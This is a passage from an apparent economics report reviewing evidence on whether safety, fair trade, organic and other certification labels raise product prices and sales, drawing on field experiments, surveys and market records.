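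In another experiment, described in *Investigating Users' Decision-making for Data Privacy Controls*, Ul Haque and Khan (2025) offered 265 Americans entry into a lottery for a $30 camera or smart light bulb. Participants could choose to also receive either a year of extra privacy controls or about $10, $20 or $30 in cash if they won. Twenty-six per cent chose the privacy controls, 66 per cent chose the cash and the rest stayed out of the lottery. The controls were more popular with people who could win a camera (36 per cent) than with those who could win a light bulb (16 per cent).

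This wasn't a test of a safety label, and some people took the cash because they dislike subscriptions. Still, it suggests that a maker would find more customers for certified security where the danger is obvious. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), an AI experiment covered in a later section, had a more favourable result, but its label guaranteed that no data would leak, a guarantee few real certifiers could make.

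### Polls from people who sell certificates

NSF, an American certifier of water filters and other products, reports that 72 per cent of consumers are more likely to buy marked products. This is weak evidence that a mark increases sales. NSF earns money from firms that want its mark, so it has a reason to ask questions that produce a high number and to publish flattering results. The percentage also doesn't measure how much more consumers would pay. Somebody who would pay one cent more for a marked filter counts the same as somebody who would pay $20 more, and "more likely" could mean a change too small to affect what they buy.

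Trade publications report similar numbers. SecurityInfoWatch's *The Smart Money* reports that over half of American households with internet access say they would pay more for devices that either have an independent security certification or store data locally. Because the figure combines the two features, it doesn't show how many people would pay for certification alone. The article includes the question "Are you ready to sell it?" and is aimed at companies that install home security systems.

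A maker deciding whether to certify would learn more from even a small choice experiment, because people in it at least have to weigh the safety label against a price.

### What surveys can still show

Surveys are better at comparing labels than at predicting sales, because if buyers exaggerate equally for every label, the ranking stays the same. When Johnson and colleagues showed people three kinds of label, 47 per cent thought one that listed security information would be the most helpful, 41 per cent chose an A-to-G grade, and 13 per cent chose a simple seal of approval. People also found the seal slightly harder to understand. Many safety marks are seals, so certifiers may be using the format that buyers find least helpful. The Cyber Trust Mark's QR code will give more information only to shoppers who scan it.

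People's preferences among labels can change once they have used them. Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, tested four designs on 500 participants. Participants at first thought labels with more information would help them most, but after using the labels to compare products, they moved towards designs that took less mental effort.

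Surveys can also reveal wording that misleads people. Emami-Naeini and colleagues asked participants what "no access control" meant on a label. It meant that the owner couldn't control who used the device, but 60 per cent got it wrong. Nearly all of those took the warning as good news, thinking that the manufacturer had no control over the device. More than half also misunderstood "identifiable" cloud storage, often thinking that only they could log in and see their data. People who understood the terms would pay about $4 more for an improvement, so a maker might earn more by making the label clearer, without changing the device.

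In the same study, participants would pay about $23 less for a speaker with the least protective label than for one with no security information. The theory of unravelling in the previous section depends on buyers assuming the worst about sellers who disclose nothing, and these participants did not. Fifteen of the 50 explained that they would expect an unlabelled speaker to be much like others on the market. A maker with poor security would then do best to leave the label off, which is one reason Emami-Naeini and colleagues recommend making labels compulsory.

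## What happened when labels were tested on real purchases

In surveys, people said they would pay at least a quarter more than the normal price for a secure device. Shoppers spending their own money are less willing to pay extra. In the most careful experiment, a label raised coffee sales by about a tenth at an unchanged price, but one of the two labelled coffees lost nearly a third of its sales when its price rose 9 per cent. In the trial that came closest to safety certification, sales rose while people handed out leaflets, then fell back within weeks.

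### Fair trade coffee in 26 stores

For *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira ran experiments in 2008 and 2009 in 26 New England stores of a grocery chain. They chose two coffees sold from bulk bins, a French roast at $11.99 a pound and a blend at $10.99. Both already had Fair Trade certification, which guarantees farmers in developing countries a minimum price, but the stores had hardly advertised it. The French roast's bins had only a half-inch black-and-white logo that a casual shopper would probably have missed. The experiments therefore measured what a seller gains by making an existing certification more visible.

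The researchers sorted the stores into similar pairs and randomly chose which store in each pair would get the Fair Trade label first. They removed the small logos and put a two-inch Fair Trade label on the bins in the chosen stores. The other stores got a label of the same size and colour that named only the coffee's brand, because any bright new sticker might attract buyers. After four weeks the stores swapped labels.

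Sales of the two coffees together were about 10 per cent higher with the Fair Trade label. The blend gained 13 per cent and the French roast 8 per cent, although the latter gain is less certain. An average store sold $199 of the French roast and $99 of the blend each week, so the label added only about $29 a week per store.

Some of that money would otherwise have gone to coffees in the neighbouring bins. Sales of a darker French roast without the label fell by 9 per cent, and total sales of coffee from the bins rose by only 1.6 per cent, which could easily be chance. One company supplied all of these coffees, so lower sales of the others offset part of its gain on the labelled ones.

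In a second experiment, all the stores displayed a Fair Trade label, and half of them at a time charged $1 more for both coffees. A sign said that the higher price supported Fair Trade. Sales of the French roast were 2 per cent higher at $12.99 than at $11.99, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 13 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. Sales of the blend fell by about 30 per cent when its price rose from $10.99 to $11.99, a much clearer result. Some of its buyers seem to have switched to a Colombian coffee, the only one still priced at $10.99.

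On these figures, the extra dollar would raise the store's revenue from the French roast by about a tenth and cut its revenue from the blend by about a quarter. The label did little to limit the blend's loss of sales. In the chain's earlier sales promotions, a 1 per cent change in a coffee's price typically moved its sales by about 4 per cent in the opposite direction. At that rate, a 9 per cent price rise would cut an unlabelled coffee's sales by about 36 per cent, not much more than the fall in the labelled blend's sales.

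Coffee drinkers' own predictions were more optimistic. Hainmueller and colleagues cite a 2006 survey in which more than half of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least a dollar more per pound for Fair Trade coffee.

The stores were also a favourable place to test the label. The researchers questioned about 450 shoppers there, and 90 per cent knew what the label meant. Two national surveys from 2006 and 2007 put recognition at 39 and 23 per cent. The chain was fairly expensive and had a reputation for supporting social causes. But the experiments coincided with a severe recession, when people were presumably watching prices more closely than usual.

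### Towels that sold better at a higher price

An earlier experiment, reported in Hiscox and Smyth's *Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards?*, ran for about five months in 2005 at ABC Carpet and Home, an upmarket furnishings store in Manhattan. The store sold two brands of towel and two brands of candle. For one brand of each, it put up a sign saying that workers had made the goods under fair and safe conditions. After a month it raised the labelled brands' prices by 10 per cent, and a month later by 20 per cent. Then it took the signs down and restored the old prices.

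Hiscox and Smyth estimate that the sign alone raised sales of the labelled brands by around 10 per cent, and that sales rose by 16 to 33 per cent when the store also charged more for them. They suggest that the higher price may have made the claim more believable. Shoppers may also have assumed that the more expensive towels were better. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the store never raised the price of a brand that had no sign.

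The store's weekly sales give reasons for doubt. Christy, the labelled towel brand, rose from 29 per cent of towel sales in the first month to 46 per cent in the month with the 20 per cent mark-up, but its sales fell from $609 to $481 a week. Its share grew because sales of the other brand, Besana, fell much further, from $1,516 to $559. The labelled candle brand's share of dollars spent rose from 53 to 61 per cent, but the same purchases at the old prices would have given it about 57 per cent.

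Hiscox and Smyth used sales from earlier months to adjust for seasons and trends, and Christy might have done even worse without the sign. But the test used only one store, which went through the stages in a fixed order, so anything else that affected one brand in a particular month would look like an effect of the sign. The store moved the sign to Besana for the last two weeks, but the result was inconclusive.

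The store based the sign on letters from the manufacturers, not on a certificate, and nobody inspected the factories. Besana and the second candle brand had sent the same assurances as their rivals, so any customers Christy gained because of the sign came from a brand that, as far as the store knew, treated its workers just as well.

Hiscox and Smyth also describe an experiment by Kimeldorf and colleagues, who put two groups of identical socks in a Michigan department store and labelled one group as the product of good working conditions. At equal prices, 43 per cent of customers bought the labelled socks. When the labelled socks cost more, about 25 per cent did. A quarter of buyers paying extra is a decent market. It is odd that most customers passed over the labelled socks when prices were equal, but they may not have read the label.

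In *Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards*, Woloski, Broukhim and colleagues (2011) report that labeling polo shirts sold on eBay with the factories' certified standards had a substantial positive effect.

### Flour tested for poison

A safety label should appeal to buyers more than a fair trade or fair labour label does, because it can protect their own families, while the other labels help someone else.

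Kenya is a good place to test whether safety labels affect what people buy. A mould that grows on maize, the country's staple food, produces aflatoxin, a poison that nobody can see or taste. Long exposure can cause liver cancer. The legal limit is 10 parts per billion, but enforcement is weak, and in 2013 researchers found that 26 per cent of branded flour samples exceeded the limit.

Hoffmann, Moser and Herrman (2018), in *Demand for Aflatoxin-Safe Maize in Kenya*, worked with Osho Grain Millers, the first Kenyan miller to state on its flour label that an outside programme had verified its aflatoxin testing. Texas A&M University runs the programme, which requires the miller to test incoming maize and every finished batch. Auditors check the records weekly. The research budget covered Osho's extra costs.

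All 73 shops in the trial sold the labelled flour, so the trial can't show the effect of the label alone. The researchers varied the promotion. In 24 shops, nobody drew attention to the label. The other 49 displayed a poster about aflatoxin and the label, and field staff handed out leaflets, either for one week or for three separate weeks. In about half of those 49 shops, the flour was also roughly 10 per cent cheaper during the first week of leaflets, and in some of them during the second.

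| Period | Change in sales with leaflets only | Change in sales with leaflets and a discount |
|---|---|---|
| First campaign week | +22% | +273% |
| Next three weeks | +12%, could be chance | +55% |
| Second campaign week | +36%, borderline | +202% |
| Next three weeks | +7%, could be chance | +48% |
| Third campaign week (leaflets only in both groups) | +9%, could be chance | +40%, could be chance |
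| Seven to nine weeks later | −16%, could be chance | −9%, could be chance |

Leaflets worked only while people were handing them out, and by the third round they had no clear effect. The discount kept sales up for several weeks after it ended, but that gain faded too.

About five months after a single week of leaflets, 31 per cent of shoppers could still name the promoted brand, compared with 8 per cent in the shops without a campaign. Shoppers didn't dislike the flour, since about 40 per cent of people ranked it first in a blind tasting of porridge made from three brands. Hoffmann and colleagues think that the leaflets made people think about aflatoxin for a few days, after which they went back to choosing by habit and price. Hoffmann and Wu add in *The challenges of influencing consumer behavior to improve food safety* that the message might have worked better coming from a government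 than from a private company.

The new label achieved little on its own. In shops without leaflets, only 7.5 per cent of shoppers knew that the flour had been tested, although the label had been on every packet for months. When interviewers showed people four logos and asked which one meant that flour had passed aflatoxin testing, about a quarter chose correctly, the share expected from guessing.

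A rapid test cost a miller at most $16 for a ten-tonne load, or less than 0.2 cents per kilogram, while the discount alone cost 5 cents per kilogram. Osho competed on price, and its margins were far smaller than the discount. In the journal version of their paper, Hoffmann, Moser and Herrman (2021) conclude that it is unrealistic to expect companies serving mass markets in poorer countries to invest heavily in advertising food safety. Even so, 13 Kenyan firms belonged to the programme by 2018. They may have joined more to protect their brands than to increase sales, since a government recall can do a brand permanent damage.

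### When the danger is in your own kitchen

Other trials in Kenya had larger or longer-lasting effects, and in each of them somebody told people about the danger in person.

In *Demand for Safer Food in Developing Countries*, Ordonez (2016) arranged for four shops to sell flour that had passed an aflatoxin test at 20 per cent more than the same brand untested. Interviewers stopped 349 customers on their way in, told them tested flour was available and described the health risks of aflatoxin. In an earlier pilot, 53 per cent of customers had bought tested flour at that premium, and almost everyone had bought it at smaller ones. The most persuasive message in the main experiment was that a quarter of the flour on sale locally was contaminated, far more than most customers had assumed. Customers spent real money, but they had just heard about the health risks from an interviewer, so the result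 is closer to the surveys in the previous section than to an ordinary shopping trip.

Kariuki and Hoffmann (2019), in *Can information drive demand for safer food?*, waited longer before measuring. They visited 979 households in the town of Meru and told all of them about aflatoxin. They also told most households which two brands were less likely to be contaminated, and offered some of that group a test of the flour in their kitchen. Nine or ten weeks later, households that had heard about the safer brands were 9 percentage points more likely to be using one of them than households that had not. The whole gain came from households that had been offered a test, and naming the brands without offering one made no clear difference. About one in ten flour samples failed the test, and the effect was largest in those households.

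These groups weren't perfectly comparable, because the researchers didn't go back to households that had no flour to test. Kariuki and Hoffmann allowed for this in their analysis, but the problem still makes the result less certain.

*Consumer Response to Food Safety Risk Information* (Hoffmann, Murphy and Kariuki, 2024) studied about 1,450 households in low-income parts of Nairobi. Interviewers told two-thirds of them that packaged flour contained less than half as much aflatoxin as flour from small local mills, and left a poster in the home. This is cheaper than testing every kitchen, which would be far too expensive for a flour company. Two months later, 47 per cent of the households given this information had packaged flour, compared with 33 per cent of the rest.

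This is a big change for a short conversation. But the two kinds of flour cost about the same, so nobody had to pay extra for safety. The advice also favoured every packaged brand equally. If one miller had paid for the interviewers and posters, most of the new customers would have gone to its competitors. Akerlof described this problem, in which the whole group of sellers shares the reward for quality.

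### Los Angeles makes restaurants show their grades

In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced restaurant window cards showing each restaurant's hygiene inspection result. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores then rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Customers moving to cleaner restaurants couldn't explain the whole drop, so restaurants had probably become cleaner too.

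Customers do care about hygiene when they can see a restaurant's grade from the street. But these cards weren't voluntary certificates. Inspectors visited the restaurants anyway, and the rules came to require restaurants to display their cards in the window whatever the grade. Before that, restaurants seldom showed customers their inspection reports.

A restaurant may gain more from a good grade when every restaurant has to display one than when display is voluntary. Under a voluntary scheme, passers-by may think nothing of a window without a grade card. When every window has a card, they can easily spot a C and see that a restaurant with an A did better than others.

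The industry as a whole may gain no extra sales. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?*, an evaluation of a city's restaurant grades, found that grading improved restaurants' compliance with food safety rules but found little sign of higher sales in the period just after it began. This resembles the example of the two kettle makers who both certify, because diners get cleaner kitchens while restaurants share about the same amount of money as before.

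### Badges, seals and licences online

Online shoppers can't inspect the goods or meet the seller, so a certificate might be worth more to them. The evidence is mixed.

eBay gives a Top Rated badge to sellers with a good service record. In *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, published in 2015, Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus compared near-identical listings on eBay's British site from sellers with and without the badge. The badge increased demand. It helped most in categories where few other sellers had one, where many listings competed for the same buyers, and when the seller had only a short track record.

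The criteria for a badge affect sellers as well as buyers. In *Designing Quality Certificates* (2025), Hui, Jin and Liu studied eBay's decision to base its seller badge less on buyers' complaints and more on things a seller controls, such as prompt shipping. Sellers improved on the measures that counted towards the new badge, and sales became more concentrated among large sellers. So a certificate can shift customers between sellers even if the total number of customers stays the same.

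Özpolat and colleagues tested a trust seal, a small image showing that an outside company vouches for a shopping site. They randomly chose which visitors to several hundred online retailers saw the seal. Visitors who saw it were more likely to complete a purchase. The section on the safety of certified firms covers whether sites with seals deserve that trust.

Farronato, Fradkin, Larsen and Brynjolfsson found that people using a website to hire tradesmen for work on their homes responded strongly to prices and reviews but hardly at all to verified licences. The site checked tradesmen's licences and added the result to their profiles, sometimes after they had begun bidding for jobs, so the researchers could compare customers' choices before and after a verified licence appeared. Unlike a voluntary certificate, a licence is required by law for many of these jobs. Customers may have assumed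 that everyone on the site was licensed, in which case they learned nothing new from the check.

### When a label changes what people buy

Labels seem to raise sales only when shoppers can't miss them while choosing. The French roast was already certified before the experiment, and its sales rose when its logo grew from half an inch to two inches. The Kenyan flour had its label on the packet all along, but sales rose only when somebody stood nearby explaining it. Online, a seal or badge can sit next to the button the customer is about to press.

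It also helps if few rivals have the same mark. The two coffees were the only Fair Trade ones in the bins, and eBay's badge was worth more in categories where it was scarce. Rarity isn't enough, though, since Osho had the only verified flour in Kenya and still lost its extra customers within weeks.

The role of personal benefit is less clear. If it were decisive, safe flour should have outperformed fair trade coffee, and it didn't. In Meru, people changed their behaviour when they received evidence about the flour in their own kitchen, while a general warning with the names of safer brands had little effect. Buyers probably need to believe that the danger applies to them, and most safety marks give no information about that. A mark on a kettle shows that it passed a test, but not how many other kettles would fail.

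A label also helps sellers less when buyers have other information they trust. On the home-services site, customers could read previous clients' reviews of a plumber. On eBay, sellers with a long history gained less from the badge than newcomers did. Customers may rely on reviews even though they are a poor guide to safety.

Price remains an obstacle even when the label is prominent, familiar and rare. The coffee label was all three, and buyers of the blend still left when its price rose by a dollar. A maker with a cheap product and price-conscious customers should probably expect a safety mark to bring some extra sales at the old price, and should be wary of raising the price to cover the mark's cost.

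### What a trial of a few weeks misses

Each coffee experiment kept a label or a price in place for about four weeks, so rivals had no time to respond by getting certified, cutting prices or advertising something else. A 10 per cent gain during those weeks is therefore what a firm might earn while it is the only one with a prominent label. The next section uses the long-run records of organic and fair trade goods to consider how much of that gain would last once competitors had labels too.

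Competitors can react quickly when they are allowed to. In Kenya, the researchers ran discounts on one brand of flour in a few dozen shops. They planned a third round but cancelled it at the request of the miller, Osho, because other shops that stocked the flour complained about not getting the discount.

Researchers who measure sales for only a few days or weeks can also mistake customers' curiosity for loyalty. If the Kenyan researchers had stopped after the first week, they would have reported a 22 per cent gain from leaflets and almost a fourfold increase from leaflets with a discount. They kept recording for 13 weeks after the last leaflets and found that the extra sales had disappeared.

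Short trials could also underestimate a label's effect on sales. Most shoppers in the coffee stores already knew what Fair Trade meant from years of publicity that the stores hadn't paid for. The Kenyan label was new, and shoppers in the control shops couldn't tell it from the other logos. It might have sold more flour after ten years of publicity, but a miller with thin margins would have had to pay for that publicity before seeing the extra sales.

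## What price and sales records show

Shop and trade records cover years of ordinary buying, so rivals have had time to respond to a label. But labels were not assigned at random, so it is harder to tell how much a label affected prices or sales. The records show a large and lasting premium for organic food. Energy and fish labels earn smaller premiums, and the certified producer may never receive the extra money that shoppers pay. Car buyers pay for safety, but there is little direct evidence that crash-test ratings raise sales.

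### Separating the label from the product

Certified products may cost more partly because they are better in other ways, so researchers use a method called hedonic regression to estimate how much each recorded feature adds to the price. Suppose certified kettles sell for $42 on average and uncertified ones for $30. If steel bodies account for $5 of the $12 gap and well-known brands for $4, the certification premium is the remaining $3, or 10 per cent of the uncertified price.

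In practice, the calculation usually looks something like this:

log(price) = a + b × label + c × steel + d × brand + error

Here "label" is 1 for a certified kettle and 0 for any other. If *b* is 0.10, certified kettles cost about 10 per cent more than uncertified ones with the same recorded features.

If one famous maker certifies everything it sells and its rivals certify nothing, the data can't separate the value of the label from the value of the brand. Adjusting for brand can also understate the label's value if years of certification helped build the brand's reputation.

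Unrecorded differences in quality usually make the price premium for certified products look too large. If certified kettles are also quieter and nobody recorded the noise, the estimated premium for the label will include what buyers paid for quietness. The best remedy is to compare the same product sold with and without the label.

### Refrigerators that lost their label

Energy Star is a voluntary US government mark for energy-efficient products. In *Bunching with the Stars*, Houde (2022) studied its effect on refrigerator prices at a large American retailer. Certified models had list prices 12 to 16 per cent higher than models that had never qualified, but they were also larger and more likely to have an ice maker or a stainless steel finish.

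In April 2008 the government tightened the standard, and 1,193 of the 2,752 models in Houde's data lost the label although the refrigerators had not changed. Houde compared their prices with those of other models before and after that date. The label was worth between 1.7 and 5.9 per cent of the list price, and between 0.9 and 2.9 per cent of the price customers paid. Two other comparisons, one of them between refrigerators that differed only in energy use, also gave premiums between 1 and 6 per cent. Most of the original price gap therefore came from other features.

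Even these estimates may be too high. The prices of other models rose, while the refrigerators that lost the label didn't suddenly become cheaper. When Houde left out models that had never been certified, three of the four estimates for prices actually paid were too small to distinguish from zero.

Buyers differ in how they use the Energy Star label. *How Consumers Respond to Environmental Certification and the Value of Energy Information* (Houde, 2014) found that some would pay far more for the label than they would save on electricity. Others considered electricity costs but ignored the label, and some ignored both. American refrigerators already carry a compulsory label estimating running costs, so Energy Star gives careful buyers no new information, and its commercial value comes from buyers who want a simple yes or no.

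When a certification is pass-or-fail, manufacturers design products that just meet its requirement. To qualify for Energy Star, a refrigerator had to use 15 per cent less electricity than the legal maximum from 2004, and 20 per cent less from 2008. Houde found that models clustered at either the legal limit or the Energy Star requirement, and that few did much better than the label required. When the government announced a stricter requirement, manufacturers brought out models within a year that met it.

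A pass-or-fail safety mark would probably have the same effect. A kettle that passes comfortably gets the same mark as one that barely passes, so its maker has little commercial reason to pay for the extra margin. Raising the standard could do more for safety than persuading more shoppers to look for the mark.

Energy Star was also unusually cheap to earn. For most of its history, manufacturers only had to send the government a list of qualifying products, based on tests the law already required. Even a 1 per cent premium could cover the cost of that paperwork, though not necessarily the cost of a more efficient refrigerator. Houde's model suggests that if the government charged manufacturers for the label, they would pass almost all of the fee on to customers.

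### Organic food

The organic label has the longest record of any mass-market label that people buy partly for their own health. The US version certifies farming methods, such as avoiding genetic engineering and controlling pests mainly without synthetic chemicals, rather than the safety of the food.

Some of the price differences are very large. In the last full week of December 2025, Dairy Market News (2025), a bulletin from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), put the average advertised price of a half-gallon of organic milk at $5.07, against $1.72 for conventional milk. Two weeks earlier, it reported a price of $5.11 for a large tub of organic yogurt and $3.16 for a conventional one, a premium of 62 per cent. These comparisons use advertised prices and don't adjust for brand. The differences can also change quickly, as the organic milk price had risen 33 cents in a week.

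*Organic Situation Report, 2025 Edition*, a USDA review (Raszap Skorbiansky, 2025), reports retail premiums for organic food from under 10 per cent to over 120 per cent. Fruit and vegetables typically earn smaller premiums than eggs, dairy and processed food.

Organic food sells at a high price but makes up a small part of the market. Organic Grower (2026) reports that Americans spent $70.1 billion on it in 2025, or 6.1 per cent of all food sales. According to FiBL's *Global organic market hits all-time high in 2024* (2026), Switzerland had the highest share of any country, at 12.3 per cent. Because organic food costs more, it probably makes up an even smaller share of the food people eat.

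Demand also depends on household budgets. Raszap Skorbiansky shows that inflation-adjusted sales of organic food in the United States fell from $68.4 billion in 2020 to $63.8 billion in 2023, while food prices rose unusually fast. Organic products' share of frozen food sales fell from 7.3 per cent in 2019 to 5.5 per cent in 2023, but their share of fruit and vegetable sales stayed at about 15 per cent.

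Sales have since recovered, but some premiums have lagged. Wholesale premiums for organic apples, strawberries and spinach in San Francisco fell gradually in the years to 2023. The Packer's *Defying Inflation* (2026) reports that sales of organic produce grew 3.5 per cent in dollars and 4.3 per cent in pounds in the year to March 2026. The average price per pound therefore fell by almost 1 per cent.

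### Whether farmers come out ahead

The premium shoppers pay for organic food benefits a farmer only if it covers the extra cost of farming organically. *Financial competitiveness of organic agriculture on a global scale* (Crowder and Reganold, 2015) combined 44 studies covering 55 crops in 14 countries and compared the premium farmers received with the premium they needed to match conventional profits.

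| Organic compared with conventional | Individual crops | Whole crop rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 10% lower | 18% lower |
| Labour costs | 13% higher | 7% higher |
| Profit without a premium | 23% lower | 27% lower |
| Premium needed to break even | 5% | 7% |
| Premium received | 32% | 29% |
| Profit with the premium | 35% higher | 22% higher |

Profit here means net present value, which counts income over several years and gives less weight to later income. Total costs were about the same for both kinds of farming because organic farmers spent more on labour but less on fertiliser and pesticides.

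The break-even premiums look a little low. With 10 per cent less to sell and identical costs, a farmer would need prices 11 per cent higher to earn the same revenue. Costs may have been slightly lower in practice, or the typical figures may come from different sets of studies. Either way, farmers received a much larger premium than they needed to break even.

Crowder and Reganold found no decline in the organic premium over 40 years of studies, although in theory other farmers should have entered the market and competed that profit away. One likely reason is that entry is slow and expensive. American farmers must follow organic rules for three years before they can use the label, and few get a good premium during that time.

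A farmer with $10,000 of annual sales who loses a tenth of the crop by going organic would lose $3,000 over three years without a premium. A 32 per cent premium would then raise annual sales to $11,880, so the farmer would recover the loss in less than two years, leaving aside certification fees. If the premium had fallen to 15 per cent by then, recovery would take more than eight years. Farmers who fear that result may never go organic, which helps to protect those already certified from competition.

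### Paying for health or for the planet

Sales of organic milk don't show how much of the premium buyers pay for their health and how much for the environment, because every carton offers both. Raszap Skorbiansky writes that people's reasons for buying organic food include a wish to avoid pesticide residues, a belief that it is healthier and concern for the environment. Consumers don't fully understand the label, however. In a trade association survey that she cites, 40 per cent didn't know that organic food excludes genetic engineering.

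Other labels offer some indirect evidence. A sustainable fishing label, which does nothing for the buyer's health, typically carries a smaller price premium than an organic label on milk or yogurt. This fits the idea that people pay more to protect themselves, but organic food also costs more to produce, and producers would eventually stop supplying it if the price didn't cover that cost.

Some buyers pay much more for an Energy Star refrigerator than they will save on electricity, so private benefit may not be their only motive. Houde suggests that they may enjoy doing something good, or may assume that a certified refrigerator is better in other ways. If the second explanation is right, they are still paying for a benefit to themselves.

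Shoppers probably pay extra for organic food more for their health than for the environment, though price and sales records can't prove it. If so, a safety certificate should raise the price a product can command more when it protects the buyer than when it protects other people. But buyers who know little about a label may be paying for benefits it doesn't guarantee.

### Fish that costs more in the shop

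The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) label identifies fish from fisheries that meet a sustainability standard. FishWise's *The Elusive Price Premium* summarises a study by Roheim, Asche and Santos (2011) of 24 frozen pollock products in British supermarkets, half of which had the label. Labelled products cost 14.2 per cent more after adjustment for brand, package size and type of product. In German shops, the premium was about 31 per cent for cod and 4 per cent for pollock, but there was none for saithe.

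Fishers may receive none of the extra money that shoppers pay for certified fish. In *Price premiums for providing eco-labelled seafood*, Blomquist, Bartolino and Waldo examined landing records for certified Swedish cod from 2011 and 2012. They found no premium at the dock, although labelled cod cost more in shops. They suggest that the structure of Swedish fish processing and retailing may partly explain this. If fishers have only a few possible buyers, those buyers don't have to share the premium.

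The same researchers had a better comparison after the fishery's certification was suspended in 2015. *Price premiums for eco-labelled seafood* reports that small cod earned about 11 per cent more at the dock before the suspension, but larger cod earned no premium. The premium also depended on the product in Norway. In *Can eco-labels tune a supply chain?*, Sogn-Grundvåg, Bronnmann and colleagues found that certified haddock sold as expensive loins earned a 14 per cent premium at a stage before the shops, but cheaper haddock products earned none.

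A label can help a supplier without raising the product's price, because keeping a product on the shelf could be worth more than charging slightly more for it. In British supermarkets, MSC-labelled fish products were much less likely than unlabelled ones to stop being sold. The label may not explain all of this difference, since shops may have chosen better-selling products to carry it.

### How coffee growers lost their premium

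Fair trade sets a minimum price that is supposed to send shoppers' money to farmers. When the market price is higher, farmers get that instead, and in either case they get a small payment for community projects. *Fair Trade and Free Entry* (de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet, 2015) found that farmers did receive the promised price, but could sell only a small part of their certified coffee at that price.

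The study used 13 years of records from a large association of Central American coffee cooperatives. Some deliveries were split, with part sold as fair trade and the rest as ordinary coffee in the same month. Because both parts were the same coffee, hidden differences in quality couldn't explain the price gap.

The premium was largest when coffee prices collapsed. From 2001 to 2003, fair trade coffee sold for roughly 60 cents a pound more than ordinary coffee, which sold for about 61 cents. But the association had certified its entire crop, and over the whole period it sold only between 13 and 28 per cent of each year's coffee as fair trade. Averaged over all the certified coffee, the premium from 2001 to 2003 was only 10.4 cents a pound.

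A grower's gain depends on three numbers:

gain per certified pound = share sold as fair trade × premium − cost of certification

Certification cost about 3 cents a pound. If the premium is 10 cents, growers break even when they sell 30 per cent of their certified crop as fair trade. More growers will certify as long as they expect a gain, which pushes the share down towards that level. De Janvry and colleagues estimated that the share was 31.6 per cent when the minimum price wasn't in force, close to the predicted 30 per cent.

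Growers gained an average of 2.5 cents a pound over the whole period, but lost 1.2 cents from 2005 to 2009. They didn't have to pay for certification until 2004. If they had paid 3 cents throughout, the average gain would have been about 1.4 cents. De Janvry and colleagues estimate the benefit to a typical Guatemalan grower at $20 to $50 a year.

The fair trade rules help explain this. They set a price but didn't limit how much coffee could be certified, and certifiers earned a fee for each certification. New growers couldn't undercut the fair trade price, so they took a share of the sales. Organic farmers had more protection from new competitors because entry took years. In *Surveying the Landscape*, a review of sustainability labels, Vollmer (2010) reported little evidence that premiums last and thought producers were probably not the main beneficiaries. The evidence on fair trade coffee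 supports both points, but Crowder and Reganold's organic farmers are an exception to both.

### Ford sells safety in 1956

Cars are the best consumer test of whether safety sells, because they are expensive, people shop for them carefully and everybody knows that crashes kill. In the best-known case, Ford introduced a package called Lifeguard Design for its 1956 models, with stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to do less damage to the driver's chest. Seat belts and a padded dashboard cost extra. Ford advertised the package heavily, but Chevrolet still sold more cars. Henry Ford II is usually credited with remarking that Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, was selling safety while Chevrolet was selling cars, and the industry took the lesson that safety doesn't sell.

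Lee Iacocca, who was a Ford sales manager in Philadelphia during the campaign, called it a failure in his 1984 autobiography. He says an offer to sell 1956 Fords for $56 a month rescued sales in his district.

The production figures don't clearly support the story that safety ruined Ford's sales in 1956. Chevrolet, Ford's main rival, outproduced it that year, but had also been well ahead in 1955, a record year for the industry. Between the 1955 and 1956 models, Chevrolet's output fell from about 1.70 million cars to 1.57 million, or 8 per cent, while Ford's fell from about 1.45 million to 1.41 million, or 3 per cent. Ralph Nader argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) that Ford stopped promoting safety partly because General Motors, Chevrolet's owner, pressed it to.

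This doesn't show that the campaign worked either. Ford's cheap credit may have brought in the customers, and the two companies' cars differed in styling and engines as well as safety. One year of data on two competitors isn't enough to separate these causes. Ford was also vouching for its own cars, so the episode is about safety advertising rather than outside certification.

Attitudes had changed by the time Iacocca ran Chrysler, which made driver's airbags standard across its American-built cars by 1990 and advertised them prominently. *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* (Mannering and Winston, 1995) found that buyers became willing to pay more for airbags in the early 1990s as they learned more about them.

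### What crash-test ratings can show

Car prices suggest that buyers pay for safety even without a label. *The Valuation of Risks to Life* (Atkinson and Halvorsen, 1990) compared the prices and death rates of 1978 car models and estimated that buyers paid for safety at a rate of about $3.4 million per death avoided, in 1986 dollars. At that rate, a car that cut the owner's risk of death by one in 10,000 would sell for about $340 more.

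Hidden quality is a problem here too. Safer cars may also be quieter or better built, and careful drivers may choose models with a reputation for safety, which makes those models look safer than they are. Atkinson and Halvorsen could adjust only for recorded differences between cars and drivers. They also used death records, so they estimated the value of safety itself, not of a published rating.

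The US government has published crash-test results since 1979. It later converted them into star ratings, which have appeared on new cars' window stickers since 2007. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, runs its own tests.

A terrible rating can coincide with a collapse in sales. In 1997 the European testing programme Euro NCAP gave the Rover 100, a small British car, one star for protecting adults. Sales dropped and Rover soon stopped making it. But the design dated from 1980, so the car was probably near the end of its production run anyway. The case is also weak evidence of how many buyers a maker gains by moving from four stars to five.

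Crash-test ratings, like college rankings, include bad results as well as good ones, and the testers usually get the cars from ordinary dealers. Buyers therefore have more reason to trust a good rating than a certification mark the maker paid for.

For these reasons, the effect of a crash-test rating is a rough upper limit on what a bought certificate with similar information could do for a car's sales. The limit isn't strict, because most new American cars now get four or five stars and a top rating does little to distinguish them. A certificate that only one maker held might stand out more until its rivals obtained it.

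## What happens to the sales of firms that become certified

Most certificates are not displayed in shops. Firms certified to ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, show their certificates to business customers, so researchers look for the effect in company accounts rather than in shop prices. Older studies, and studies from poorer countries, mostly find that sales grow faster after certification. The largest recent study, of British firms, finds no gain in revenue in the first years after a firm's first certificate. A new study from Rwanda finds a large gain, but from marks on products rather than management-system certificates.

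### Twelve out of twelve

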